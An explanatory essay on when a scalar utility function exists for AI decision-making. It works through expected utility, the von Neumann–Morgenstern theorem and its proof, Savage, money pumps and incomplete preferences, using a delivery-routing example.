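# Scalar utility functions for AI decision-making: when one exists and why it is hard to obtain

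## What a scalar utility function is and what is being asked of it

A scalar utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. "Scalar" means that each outcome gets a single number rather than separate scores for cost, speed, safety and so on. An agent that uses such a function calculates the average utility each available action would yield and takes the action with the highest average.

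The idea comes from economics and decision theory, the study of how a rational agent would choose. In 1926 Frank Ramsey suggested a way to measure utility, and in 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its standard form. AI researchers adopted it because most methods for training a system to act need one number to maximise, while the people who build the system nearly always care about several things. Whether those things fit into one number involves three questions, and an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to another.

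### Outcomes, preferences and lotteries

Suppose a system picks routes for a delivery firm, and each parcel arrives on time and intact, late and intact, or damaged. These are the outcomes, the results the firm cares about for their own sake. Roads and vans matter only because they affect which outcome occurs.

The firm wants the system to rank on-time parcels above late ones and late ones above damaged ones. A preference relation records, for any two options, which one the agent ranks at least as high as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses this relation to define strict preference and indifference. An agent strictly prefers A to B if it ranks A at least as high as B but not B at least as high as A. It is indifferent between them if it ranks each at least as high as the other. When applied to routing software, "prefers" describes an ordering and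 does not imply that the software wants anything.

The system never gets to pick an outcome directly, though. It picks a road, and a road is a lottery: an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Suppose that every parcel on the back road arrives late and intact, while on the motorway half the parcels arrive on time and intact and the other half arrive damaged. (It is a very bad motorway, but the round numbers keep the arithmetic short.)

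Now give a damaged parcel the number 0, a late one 6 and an on-time one 10. The expected value of a road is the average of these numbers, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability:

EU(road) = sum over outcomes of [probability of the outcome on that road × utility of the outcome]

The back road scores 1 × 6 = 6 and the motorway scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so a system with these utilities takes the back road. The motorway's 5 is an average over many parcels, each of which scores either 10 or 0.

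Utilities need not be sums of money, and often they should not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example from Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 considered a ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, but its average utility depends on the buyer's wealth, because each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. Bernoulli therefore thought that a rich man would be sensible to buy it for 9,000 ducats and a pauper would not.

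### Order alone, or order and spacing

If the system chose only between sure outcomes, any three numbers in the same order as 0, 6 and 10 would do. An ordinal utility function represents only the order of the options, so any change that preserves the order leaves it equally good. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the agent can compare every pair and its rankings contain no inconsistent chains.

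Ranking the two roads requires an expected-utility function, whose probability-weighted averages put lotteries in the right order. For such a function, the spacing between the utilities matters as well as their order. The table shows how the two roads compare if we square the utilities, and if we instead double them and add 5.

| Numbers in use | Damaged | Late, intact | On time, intact | Back road | Motorway | Road taken |
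|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (u) | 0 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 5 | Back road |
| Squared (u²) | 0 | 36 | 100 | 36 | 50 | Motorway |
| Doubled plus 5 (2u + 5) | 5 | 17 | 25 | 17 | 15 | Back road |

Squaring keeps the three outcomes in the same order, because none of the numbers is negative, but it changes their relative spacing. With the original numbers, a late parcel is 60% of the way from damaged to on time, so the motorway is the better choice only if more than 60% of its parcels arrive on time. With the squared numbers, a late parcel is 36% of the way, so the threshold falls to 36%. Since 50% of parcels sent by this motorway arrive on time, it is the better choice under the squared numbers but not under the original ones.

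Doubling every utility and adding 5 does not change the choice. An expected-utility function is fixed except for its zero point and unit, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The 0 for a damaged parcel therefore does not mean that the parcel is worthless. Comparing the numbers across people also requires further assumptions. Two customers might both have utilities of 0, 6 and 10, even though a late parcel is a nuisance to one and ruins a birthday for the other.

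Two sets of scores can both look reasonable and rank the outcomes identically, yet recommend different actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If "dry and unencumbered" scores 10, "dry with an umbrella" 5 and "wet" 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected score, 5 to 4. If the scores are 8, 4 and 2 instead, leaving it at home has the higher expected score, 4.4 to 4. Likewise, an engineer who enters 10, 6 and 0 because they look about right has decided how many broken parcels the firm will accept for the sake of speed, probably without noticing.

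Ramsey suggested using lotteries to set the middle number, an idea von Neumann and Morgenstern later took up. The firm chooses between a late parcel for certain and a gamble between an on-time parcel and a damaged one, and we adjust the odds until it is indifferent. If it is indifferent when the chance of an on-time parcel is 60%, the late parcel's number should be 60% of the way from the damaged parcel's number to the on-time parcel's.

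A number obtained this way measures willingness to gamble, and treating it as an amount of satisfaction is a further step. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls that Leonard Savage warned in 1954 against confusing the von Neumann–Morgenstern function with older notions of utility in situations without risk. Quiggin also recalls that Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty (utility in which the sizes of differences are meaningful even without risk) "a meaningless concept". Arrow's verdict is probably too strong, since some constructions of such a utility use no lotteries. But Savage's warning still applies to anyone trying to interpret a recorded utility of 6.

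### Utility, reward, reward models and happiness

Machine learning researchers often say "reward" where a decision theorist would say "utility". A utility function ranks outcomes, while a reward is a number that a learning agent receives at each step. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that train the agent to maximise the sum of those numbers. These methods are based on the reward hypothesis, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) takes this hypothesis as its starting point, but researchers dispute how far it is true.

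Sometimes rewards and utility match exactly. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of chess, where the designer can assign 1 to a winning position, −1 to a losing one and 0 to every other position. The rewards over a whole game add up to the utility of its result. The delivery firm could similarly give a reward of 10, 6 or 0 when the van reaches the door, and no reward before that.

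But suppose the firm wants to encourage punctuality and adds a reward of 1 for each of three checkpoints that a van passes on schedule. Vans on the motorway pass all three on schedule, even when parcels break. The motorway now earns 5 + 3 = 8 on average, and the back road still earns 6. The reward now favours the wrong road, although what the firm wants has not changed. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that reward functions, whether people write them by hand or learn them from data, often combine the ends people care about with the means they expect to lead to those ends.

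A second gap lies between the reward and what the trained system ends up pursuing. Mikulik (2019), in *Utility ≠ Reward*, imagines an agent that learns to reach the exit in a set of mazes where the exit door is always red. In new mazes with blue doors and red objects, it might competently go to the red objects. Both "reach the door" and "reach red things" would have earned full reward during training. The agent's policy, its complete rule for what to do in each situation, does not use the reward to select an action; the training process uses the reward to adjust the policy between actions. The maze is a thought experiment, and Mikulik uses "utility" loosely for any goal a system pursues, without claiming that trained systems maximise expected utility. The example still shows that earning full reward in training does not establish which goal the agent has learned. Turner (2022), in *Reward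 is not the optimization target*, goes further and argues that it is usually a mistake to read reward as indicating how good an outcome is, because its actual effect is to strengthen certain computations inside the model.

A reward model is a learned function that predicts how highly people would rate an output. Developers use its predictions as the reward. The delivery firm might show customers pairs of delivery records, ask which delivery they would rather have had, and fit a function that gives the chosen records higher scores. That function is only an estimate of what customers prefer, so it can be wrong, and a system that maximises it will also favour deliveries that it mistakenly scores too high.

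Contemporary decision theorists typically treat utility as a measure of preference, not happiness, and a preference can be for anything, including giving one's money away or dying to save one's child. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick did mean pleasure or happiness by "utility", and the older sense still causes confusion. The delivery system has a utility function if its choices fit one, whether or not it feels anything.

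The function also does not have to appear in the code. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* explains that rational people act as if they maximised expected utility, but need not calculate it or even have the concept. Similarly, a programmer might write a single rule, "take the motorway only if more than 60% of parcels survive it", for a system that only chooses between roads like these two. The system's choices fit the utilities 0, 6 and 10 exactly, though none of those numbers appears in the program.

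### Three questions

Someone who must supply a utility function for an AI system, or judge whether a colleague has supplied one, faces these questions in order:

1. Does any utility function reproduce the right choices? This is the question of representability.
2. If one does, is it a weighted sum of value dimensions? A value dimension is one of the things that the designer cares about, such as speed or safety, with a score of its own. A weighted sum multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
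3. Can anyone find the function, closely enough for use, from data that they could actually collect? This is the question of learnability.

A scalar utility function may not exist for a given set of preferences. If a system ranks the back road above the motorway, the motorway above the ferry and the ferry above the back road, no assignment of numbers fits, because the back road's number would have to be higher than itself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found four conditions on preferences that rule out such cycles and guarantee an expected-utility function.

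A utility function can exist even when it cannot be written as a weighted sum of the attribute scores. Say the firm ships vases, and each parcel now scores 1 or 0 for speed and 1 or 0 for being intact. Nobody cares when a smashed vase arrives, so the firm's utilities are 10 for on time and intact, 6 for late and intact, and 0 for damaged, whether on time or late. Since a smashed vase is worth no more on time than late, a weighted sum would have to give speed a weight of zero. But then an intact vase would also be worth no more on time than late, and the firm prefers it on time.

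The problem comes from combining these preferences with these two dimensions. If the firm replaces "speed" with "arrived on time and in one piece", the weights 6 and 4 reproduce its utilities exactly. So the second question can't be answered until someone specifies the dimensions. Teaching material sometimes leaves this open without saying so. A slide in Stanford University's *Multi-attribute utilities* lists a holiday's cost, flying time, beach quality and food quality, and states that a rational decision must combine all relevant factors into a single utility function. This requires only that there be one function, though it is natural to read "combine" as "weight and add".

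Even when the function is a weighted sum, its weights can be hard to find. Consider a second firm, which ships spare parts. Its customers care how soon a part arrives even if it is broken, because they can send it back and reorder sooner. Suppose their utilities are a weighted sum, with a weight of either 6 on intactness and 4 on speed, or 9 on intactness and 1 on speed. The four possible outcomes (intact and fast, intact and slow, broken and fast, broken and slow) score 10, 6, 4 and 0 under the first weights and 10, 9, 1 and 0 under the second. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, so a record of a million customers choosing between sure outcomes would fit both equally well. Bruda (2023) makes the general point in a set of lecture notes that without choices between lotteries, we can learn only the order of the prizes.

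The two candidate utility functions rank the two roads differently. On the back road every part still arrives late and intact, while on the motorway every part now arrives on time but half arrive broken. With a weight of 6 for arriving intact and 4 for arriving on time, the motorway wins by 7 to 6. With weights of 9 and 1, the back road wins by 9 to 5.5. More data of the kind the firm already has would not settle which weights are right, but it could settle the matter by asking customers about gambles, or about finer gradations such as a part with a scratch or a part that is an hour late.

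The three answers are independent in the other direction too. No weighted sum of speed and intactness represents the vase firm's preferences, but one well-chosen question about a gamble would be enough to determine its utility function. Proving that fixed weights fail therefore does not rule out a utility function or a way to obtain it.

All of this is manageable with three or four outcomes. In chess, the designer can write the function down because everyone knows which positions count as ends in themselves. Van Roy writes that in more complex domains it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to specify a suitable reward function accurately. There may be infinitely many states, and nobody has the time to say what each is worth.

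## Deriving a utility function from four conditions on choice

The delivery firm may know which of two roads it would take even if it can't say what a late parcel is worth. If such choices meet four conditions, an expected-utility function is guaranteed to exist, and the proof also shows how to find its values. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published the proof in an appendix to the second edition of their book.

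### The conditions and the theorem

A lottery p over a finite list of outcomes, x₁ to xₙ, gives them probabilities p₁ to pₙ, which add up to 1. A sure outcome counts as a lottery in which that outcome has probability 1.

An agent can also face a mixture of two lotteries, written tp + (1 − t)r, where t is the probability of lottery p and 1 − t that of lottery r. Suppose that the back road floods at random one day in four, so the vans take the back road with probability 0.75 and the motorway with probability 0.25. Every parcel on the back road arrives late. On the motorway, half arrive on time and half arrive damaged. The mixture therefore delivers 75% of parcels late, 12.5% on time and 12.5% damaged. The theory treats it as the same option as a single road with those percentages, so it assumes from the outset that the agent does not care how many stages of chance are involved.

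The four conditions are:

1. Completeness: for any lotteries p and q, the agent ranks p at least as high as q, or q at least as high as p, or both.
2. Transitivity: if the agent ranks p at least as high as q, and q at least as high as r, it ranks p at least as high as r.
3. Continuity: if q ranks between p and r, there is some probability t at which the agent is indifferent between q and tp + (1 − t)r.
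4. Independence: for any p, q and r, and any t between 0 and 1 (but not 0 or 1 itself), the agent ranks p at least as high as q exactly when it ranks tp + (1 − t)r at least as high as tq + (1 − t)r.

Because of the words "exactly when", mixing also preserves strict preference and indifference.

The theorem is that a preference relation over these lotteries meets all four conditions if and only if there is a function u, with a number for each outcome, such that

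the agent ranks p at least as high as q exactly when EU(p) ≥ EU(q), where EU(p) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

A second function v represents the same preferences exactly when v = au + b for some numbers a and b, with a greater than zero.

### The proof

Completeness means the agent can compare any two outcomes, and transitivity rules out cycles, so a finite list of outcomes has a best and a worst. Peterson, in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, credits this step to completeness, but it also requires transitivity. In the cycle of back road, motorway and ferry, the system ranks every pair, yet none of the three is best. If the agent is indifferent between the best and worst outcomes, independence makes it indifferent among all lotteries, and the utility function can assign every outcome the same number. Otherwise, the agent prefers the best outcome to the worst, and G(c)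 denotes the gamble that yields the best outcome with chance c and the worst otherwise.

If two gambles can yield only the best or the worst outcome, the agent prefers the one with the higher chance of the best. Some textbooks assume this, but it follows from independence. G(p) is the gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. By independence, the agent prefers G(0.8) to the worst outcome for certain, because the two differ only in a 0.8 share, which is the best outcome in one and the worst in the other. Replacing G(0.8) with the worst outcome a quarter of the time lowers the chance of the best outcome to 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which gives G(0.6). By independence again, the agent prefers G(0.8) to G(0.6). The same argument covers any two chances c and d with c greater than d, with the replacement made in a fraction 1 − d/c of cases.

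Every outcome x lies between the best and the worst, so by continuity there is some chance of the best outcome at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and getting x for certain. There is only one such chance, because if two different gambles were both as good as x, transitivity would make them equally good, but the one with the higher chance of the best outcome is better. We define u(x) as this chance, which is 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst.

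Denti's *Expected Utility* (2015) reaches the same match from a slightly different continuity condition, and its argument shows more clearly why completeness is needed. One set contains the chances at which the gamble is at least as good as x, and another contains the chances at which x is at least as good as the gamble. Completeness means that every chance from 0 to 1 is in at least one set. Since continuity ensures that each set includes its own endpoints, the two sets must meet. If the agent could not compare x with some of the gambles, there would be a gap between the sets, and no single chance would match x.

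A lottery p yields x₁ with probability p₁ and some other lottery r otherwise. Since the agent is indifferent between x₁ and its matching gamble, independence implies that it is also indifferent between p and a version of p with the gamble in place of x₁. The same replacement can then be made for x₂ and each remaining outcome in turn. By transitivity, the agent is indifferent between p and the final version, in which every outcome has been replaced by its matching gamble.

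That final version can end only in the best outcome or the worst. Its chance of the best is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), which is EU(p). So the agent is indifferent between p and G(EU(p)), and likewise between q and G(EU(q)). The agent prefers the gamble with the higher chance of the best outcome, so by transitivity it prefers the lottery with the higher EU.

Peterson proves the converse in the last of his three parts, showing that an agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four conditions. Any two expected utilities can be compared, and "at least as great as" is transitive, which gives completeness and transitivity. As t runs from 0 to 1, the expected utility of tp + (1 − t)r moves steadily from EU(r) to EU(p) and passes through every value between them, which gives continuity. Mixing two lotteries with r multiplies their expected utilities by t and adds (1 − t)EU(r) to each,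 which preserves their order and gives independence. An agent that violates any of the conditions therefore has no expected-utility function over those outcomes.

The deduction is about as secure as mathematics gets, because computer programs have checked it. *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) gives the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every inference. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) does the same for existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a similar program. The Isabelle proof even needed a separate lemma for the arithmetic of the quarter-time swap.

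Naudé's (2023) informal summary in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* lists completeness, transitivity and continuity as the conditions of the theorem but leaves out independence. A firm can satisfy those three and still have no expected-utility function. Suppose it scores an on-time parcel 1, a late one 0.25 and a damaged one 0, and rates each road by its average score minus the variance (the average squared distance from that average), because it dislikes unpredictable roads. A certain late parcel rates 0.25. An even gamble between on time and damaged also rates 0.25 (0.5 − 0.25), so the firm is indifferent between the two. If each option is then mixed half and half with certain on-time delivery, the mixture with the late parcel rates about 0.48 and the mixture with the gamble about 0.56. No expected-utility function fits these ratings, because the firm's indifference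 would put the utility of a late parcel exactly halfway between those of a damaged and an on-time one, and the two mixtures would then tie.

A much weaker form of independence than condition 4 is enough for the proof. According to Denti, Herstein and Milnor showed in 1953 that an agent indifferent between two options need only remain indifferent when each is mixed in equal parts with the same third option, although this makes the proof much harder. The firm that subtracts the variance violates even this weaker condition.

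### Numbers for the delivery system

The firm in the earlier example put a late parcel 60% of the way from damaged to on time. A firm that fears breakages more might be indifferent between a certain late parcel and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of an on-time parcel and a 0.2 chance of a damaged one. If we set the utility of a damaged parcel at 0 and an on-time one at 1, a late parcel has utility 0.8 for this firm. Decision theorists call the question of which probability makes the firm indifferent a standard gamble.

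Now suppose two new routes open.

| Route | On time | Late | Damaged | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast road | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.82 |
| Tunnel | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.78 |

Parcel counts can illustrate the substitution step in the proof. Of every 100 parcels sent by the coast road, 40 arrive late. The firm would be just as happy to swap each late parcel for the gamble, which on average would give 32 on-time parcels and 8 damaged ones. Together with the other 60 parcels, that makes 82 on time and 18 damaged. The same swap for the tunnel gives 78 on time and 22 damaged, so the system should take the coast road.

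The firm's utilities also imply a preference it was not asked about: it would rather have every parcel arrive late, with a utility of 0.8, than use the tunnel. The firm in the earlier example, which assigned a utility of 0.6 to a late parcel, would choose the tunnel over the coast road because their expected utilities are 0.76 and 0.74, respectively.

For m outcomes, Bonanno (2015), in the textbook *Game Theory*, counts at most m − 1 questions. One asks for a ranking of all the outcomes, and the others are standard gambles, one for each outcome between the best and the worst. The delivery firm needs two questions. But 20 yes-or-no features per outcome produce 1,048,576 outcomes, too many to reasonably ask anyone to rank. The count also assumes exact and error-free answers, which people do not give.

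The firm can add a new outcome without changing the utilities it has already assigned. Denti extends the proof to sets of options with no best or worst member by keeping two options as fixed reference points and measuring all the others against them. Suppose the firm keeps on-time delivery at 1 and damaged delivery at 0, and starts offering same-day delivery, which it prefers to on-time. If on-time delivery for certain is as good as a 0.8 chance of same-day delivery and a 0.2 chance of damaged delivery, same-day delivery gets a utility of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

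### Why only the zero point and unit are free

Multiplying every utility by a positive number a and then adding b turns each average EU(p) into aEU(p) + b. Averaging leaves b unchanged because the probabilities add up to 1. Since a is positive and the same a and b apply to every average, the averages stay in the same order.

Showing that no other function would fit requires a further argument. Bonanno first rescales any function that fits so that the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. The rescaling subtracts the worst outcome's score from every score, then divides the results by the best outcome's new score. For example, scores of 8, 2, 0 and −2 become 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

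Suppose two rescaled functions both fit the firm's preferences, but one assigns a late parcel 0.8 and the other assigns it 0.7. Both assign 0.8 to the gamble with a 0.8 chance of on-time delivery. The first function implies that the firm is indifferent between the gamble and a late parcel, while the second implies that it prefers the gamble. They cannot both be right, so at most one of the functions fits. Any two functions that fit must therefore become identical once rescaled, so they can differ only in zero point and unit.

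A statement about utilities is therefore meaningful only if it stays true under every permitted change to the numbers. "A late parcel is four-fifths of the way from damaged to on time" stays true. But doubling the numbers and adding 5 changes the ratio of on-time to late from 1 to 0.8 into 7 to 6.6, so it isn't meaningful to say that "an on-time parcel is 1.25 times as good as a late one".

### Options without chance, and chances that nobody has stated

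Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent ranks lotteries with known probabilities. In the 1950s, Gérard Debreu studied agents that rank options whose outcomes are certain, and Leonard Savage studied agents that are not given probabilities.

For finitely many sure options, completeness and transitivity are enough for an ordinal utility function. But suppose each option is a breakage rate and a delivery time, both on continuous scales. Debreu proved in 1954 that a continuous ordinal utility function exists if preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means that if a series of options approaches a limit and each option is at least as good as x, then the limit is also at least as good as x, and likewise for options no better than x. The set of options also has to be reasonably well behaved, as it is for rates and times.

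A simple, natural policy breaks the continuity condition. Suppose the firm always prefers the lower breakage rate, however tiny the difference, and looks at delivery time only to break ties. These preferences are complete and transitive, yet no utility function represents them, even an ordinal one. For each breakage rate, the function would have to assign a higher number to a one-hour delivery than to a two-hour one, leaving a gap between the two numbers. Gaps for different rates could not overlap, so each would contain a fraction that no other gap contained. But a continuous scale has more breakage rates than there are fractions. If the firm rounds its rates to a tenth of a percent, and its times to the minute up to some maximum, the list of options is finite again and the function exists.

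Debreu's function only ranks the options, so it can't determine which of two risky options to choose. In 1960 he published a version that covers risk. It requires comparisons only between 50-50 lotteries, provided that the riskless options form a continuous range.

On its first day, the delivery system would not know how many parcels break on the coast road. Savage's theory addresses this problem. According to Naudé, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory rests on objective probabilities, and Savage generalised it to subjective ones. Savage's agent ranks acts, which are rules that assign a consequence to every possible state of the world. From its choices among acts, we can infer how probable it thinks the states are.

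Suppose the firm does not know whether a new road is smooth. It can choose between two bets with the same prize, an on-time parcel in place of a damaged one. It wins the first bet if the road is smooth and the second if a ten-sided die shows 7 or lower. If the firm is indifferent between the bets and treats the ten faces as equally likely, it acts as though the road has a 0.7 chance of being smooth. Savage does without the die by assuming that the possible states can be divided finely enough for the agent's own comparisons between bets to determine the probabilities.

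His other assumptions are demanding. The agent must have a complete and transitive ranking of all acts, including ones that no one could carry out, such as delivering on time whatever the state of the road. If two acts have the same consequence in some states, changing that shared consequence must not change their ranking. This is the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart to independence. The ranking of consequences must be the same in every state, and which of two events the agent would rather bet on must not depend on the prize. If the agent meets all the assumptions, its choices determine a single set of probabilities and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero point and unit.

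That separation depends on assuming that a consequence has the same value in every state. For example, customers might forgive late parcels when the roads are icy. A firm that therefore cares little about lateness on icy days can make the same choices as a firm that thinks ice is unlikely.

| Theorem | What the agent ranks | Source of the probabilities | What the choices determine |
|---|---|---|---|
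| Debreu (1954) | Sure options | None needed | The order of the options |
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Lotteries | Stated in each lottery | Utilities, except for zero point and unit |
| Savage (1954) | Acts | The agent's own choices | The same, plus a probability for each event |

The assumptions are easiest to meet where someone can list the states and consequences, but developers also deploy AI systems elsewhere. Naudé argues that the theory confines AI systems to "small worlds" (narrow applications), in which worries about whether they share human values may become less urgent. That reassurance does not apply to the systems that developers deploy outside such settings.

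### How much the theorem rules out

A delivery system that takes the back road on odd dates and the motorway on even ones, whatever the traffic, maximises expected utility for some utility function over complete histories. A complete history records everything the system observed and did from the first day to the last. Such a history has utility 1 if every action in it is the one the system would take at that point, and 0 otherwise. The system's policy is certain to score 1, and no policy can score more. The same construction works for a van that drives in circles and throws away its parcels, and for a system that picks roads at random, if every action it might take counts as correct.

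Redescribing the outcomes removes cycles just as easily. No utility function over the three routes fits the cycle of back road, motorway and ferry. But if "the back road when the motorway was on offer" and "the back road when the ferry was on offer" count as different outcomes, the preferences no longer form a cycle.

An agent's preferences between lotteries over complete histories could still violate the four conditions. Its behaviour would not reveal this, because any behaviour is optimal under some utility function over histories. A buyer therefore learns nothing from the claim that a system maximises a utility function until someone specifies what the outcomes are.

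With coarser outcomes, the theorem has testable consequences. In an example adapted from Bonanno, the delivery firm must choose between two roads. On one, 25% of parcels arrive late and 75% damaged; on the other, 20% arrive on time and 80% damaged. If the firm picks the first road, then 0.25 × u(late) + 0.75 × u(damaged) > 0.2 × u(on time) + 0.8 × u(damaged). Subtracting 0.75 × u(damaged) from both sides and multiplying by 4 gives u(late) > 0.8 × u(on time) + 0.2 × u(damaged). So the firm must also prefer a certain late delivery to the gamble with an 80% chance of on-time delivery and a 20% chance of damage. An observer could predict this preference without knowing any of the utilities, and the prediction could turn out false.

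If it did, no assignment of numbers to the three outcomes would fit. The designer could still get a utility function by splitting "late" in two, so that a late parcel on a road where most parcels break has a different value from a late parcel on a safe road. This is sometimes right, because customers do see the two differently. But each split adds a number that the designer can choose freely, which removes some of the predictions, and the theorem doesn't determine when to stop splitting.

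The theorem also doesn't give an agent that breaks the conditions a reason to start meeting them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh write that it "justifies the objective of maximizing expected utility". That holds for an agent that already meets all four conditions, but the objective adds nothing to that agent's existing preferences. Bonanno treats a utility function as only a tool for representing a person's ranking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern similarly conceded that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose averages one may legitimately calculate.

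Anyone who has to supply the numbers must get them from the firm's preferences. The coast road's expected utility of 0.82 comes from the delivery firm's answer to a question about late parcels, so it cannot explain why the firm prefers that road. If the manager later decides that this answer was a mistake, the same proof can be used to derive new numbers from the new answer. If the firm's choices violate independence, the theorem shows that no numbers will fit them, but the firm still has to decide whether to change its choices or do without the numbers.

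## Deciding which of the four conditions to require

When a firm's choices break one of the four conditions, the firm can change those choices or give up the single function. For each condition, decision theorists have worked out what can replace the function when that condition fails, and some of the replacements are usable. The firm therefore has to weigh the argument for each condition against the difficulty of doing without it.

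### Transitivity and the money pump

The usual argument for transitivity is that an agent without it can lose money and get nothing in return. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces this "money pump" argument to Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates it with a dean who charges a new professor $20 for each of three contract changes, the last of which restores the original contract.

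The same thing can happen to a delivery system that ranks the back road above the motorway, the motorway above the ferry and the ferry above the back road. Suppose the system would pay more than $20 for each switch to a route it prefers, and its van is booked on the back road. A broker offers to change the booking to the ferry, then to the motorway, and then to the back road, charging $20 each time. The system accepts each offer because it prefers the new route to the one it has. The van is then booked on the back road again, and the firm has lost $60.

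This works only on a system that treats each choice as its last. A system that knows all three offers in advance can reason backwards from the final one. If it held the motorway booking, it would pay to return to the back road, so buying that booking would leave it on the back road with $60 gone. It prefers the ferry to that, so it pays $20 for the ferry, refuses the motorway and ends up with a route it prefers to its original one.

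Gustafsson gets round this by putting the payment first. The van again starts with a booking for the back road, and the broker offers to go away for $20. If the system refuses, the broker offers a free change to the motorway, and if it refuses that too, a free change to the ferry. Accepting any offer ends the dealings. A system with foresight reasons as follows:

1. It would accept the ferry, because it prefers the ferry to the back road.
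2. Refusing the motorway would therefore mean taking the ferry. It prefers the motorway, so it would accept the motorway.
3. Refusing to pay the broker would therefore mean taking the motorway. It prefers the back road, even at a cost of $20, so it pays.

The system could have kept the back road for nothing by refusing three times, and it knew the whole scheme from the start.

Even this pump works only if the system is willing to pay something for each preference and expects to follow its preferences later. Its choices must also depend only on the options still open, not on what it planned or turned down earlier. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, questions this last assumption, since an agent could look over all the offers, decide to refuse them and stick to that decision. Gustafsson replies that the agent would still prefer the ferry when it was offered, so sticking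 to the plan would mean acting against its preference. The agent could change that preference to make the plan easier to keep, but then its preferences would no longer be cyclic. This reply is persuasive, at least for cycles.

Transitivity can also fail without a cycle of strict preferences, and Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump does not cover such cases. Say customers don't notice a delay of ten minutes but do notice one of twenty. The firm is indifferent between arriving at 12:00 and 12:10, and between 12:10 and 12:20, but it prefers 12:00 to 12:20. Gustafsson's solution, which Mongin called the most interesting attempt to date, is to build gambles out of the three options. Here the gambles are three delivery plans whose arrival times depend on traffic:

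| Plan | Light traffic | Normal traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 12:00 | 12:20 | 12:10 |
| East | 12:20 | 12:10 | 12:00 |
| South | 12:10 | 12:00 | 12:20 |

In light traffic the firm prefers North to East, and in normal and heavy traffic it is indifferent between them. If it prefers any plan that is at least as good in every kind of traffic and better in at least one, it prefers North to East. By the same reasoning it prefers East to South and South to North, a cycle that the broker can exploit. If the three kinds of traffic are equally likely, the result is even odder, because every plan then gives the same one-in-three chance of each arrival time.

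A firm that keeps an intransitive ranking can replace the utility function with a function of two options that measures how strongly the firm prefers one to the other. Regret theories use such a function because how an agent feels about an outcome depends on what it passed up. In Peter Fishburn's version, the number for x over y is the negative of the number for y over x, and the firm compares two lotteries by averaging these numbers over every pair of outcomes they might yield.

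When preferences among the three roads form a cycle, each road loses to another, so a system told to pick the best one cannot do so. But if the three preferences are equally strong, a randomised policy that gives each road a one-third chance scores zero against every road, so it loses to none.

### Completeness and options that do not compare

Completeness is harder to defend. In 1962, Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, in a passage quoted by Duarte (2026) in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*. Aumann thought that all the axioms described real life inaccurately, but that completeness was also hard to accept as an ideal.

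The best-known argument against it is the philosopher Ruth Chang's small-improvement argument, which Goodman (2021) reconstructs in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. Someone tastes an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier than the other. Adding whipped cream definitely improves the pie, so if the two were equally tasty, the pie with cream would be tastier than the sorbet. But the person may still not find it tastier. In that case the plain pie is neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good.

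One could object that the person doesn't know which dessert is tastier. Chang chose the example to block this objection, because all that matters is how the desserts taste to the person, who has just tasted both. The objection still has some force, since it is easier to tell that cream improves a pie than to compare a pie with a sorbet. John Broome has proposed another explanation: "tastier" is vague, so there may be no definite answer about which dessert is tastier.

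Chang says the desserts are "on a par", which she considers a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equal. Other philosophers say that such options cannot be compared at all. On either view, no single utility function can represent this relation, because one number is always greater than, less than or equal to another. Goodman concludes that AI cannot, and should not, resolve hard choices, partly because machine learning requires an objective that outputs a single number. However, a designer can use more than one function.

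Suppose the delivery firm cannot settle on the utility of a late parcel. It is sure the utility lies between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where a damaged parcel is 0 and an on-time one is 1. The three routes are the tunnel and the coast road from before, plus the coast road after repairs, where one parcel in every hundred that used to arrive damaged now arrives on time.

| Route | On time / late / damaged | Expected utility if late = 0.6 | Expected utility if late = 0.8 |
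|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 70% / 10% / 20% | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Coast road | 50% / 40% / 10% | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Repaired coast road | 51% / 40% / 9% | 0.75 | 0.83 |

If the firm prefers one route to another only when every number in its range supports this, it has no preference between the tunnel and the coast road. It prefers the repaired coast road to the old one but, as with the whipped cream, the improvement doesn't make it prefer the coast road to the tunnel.

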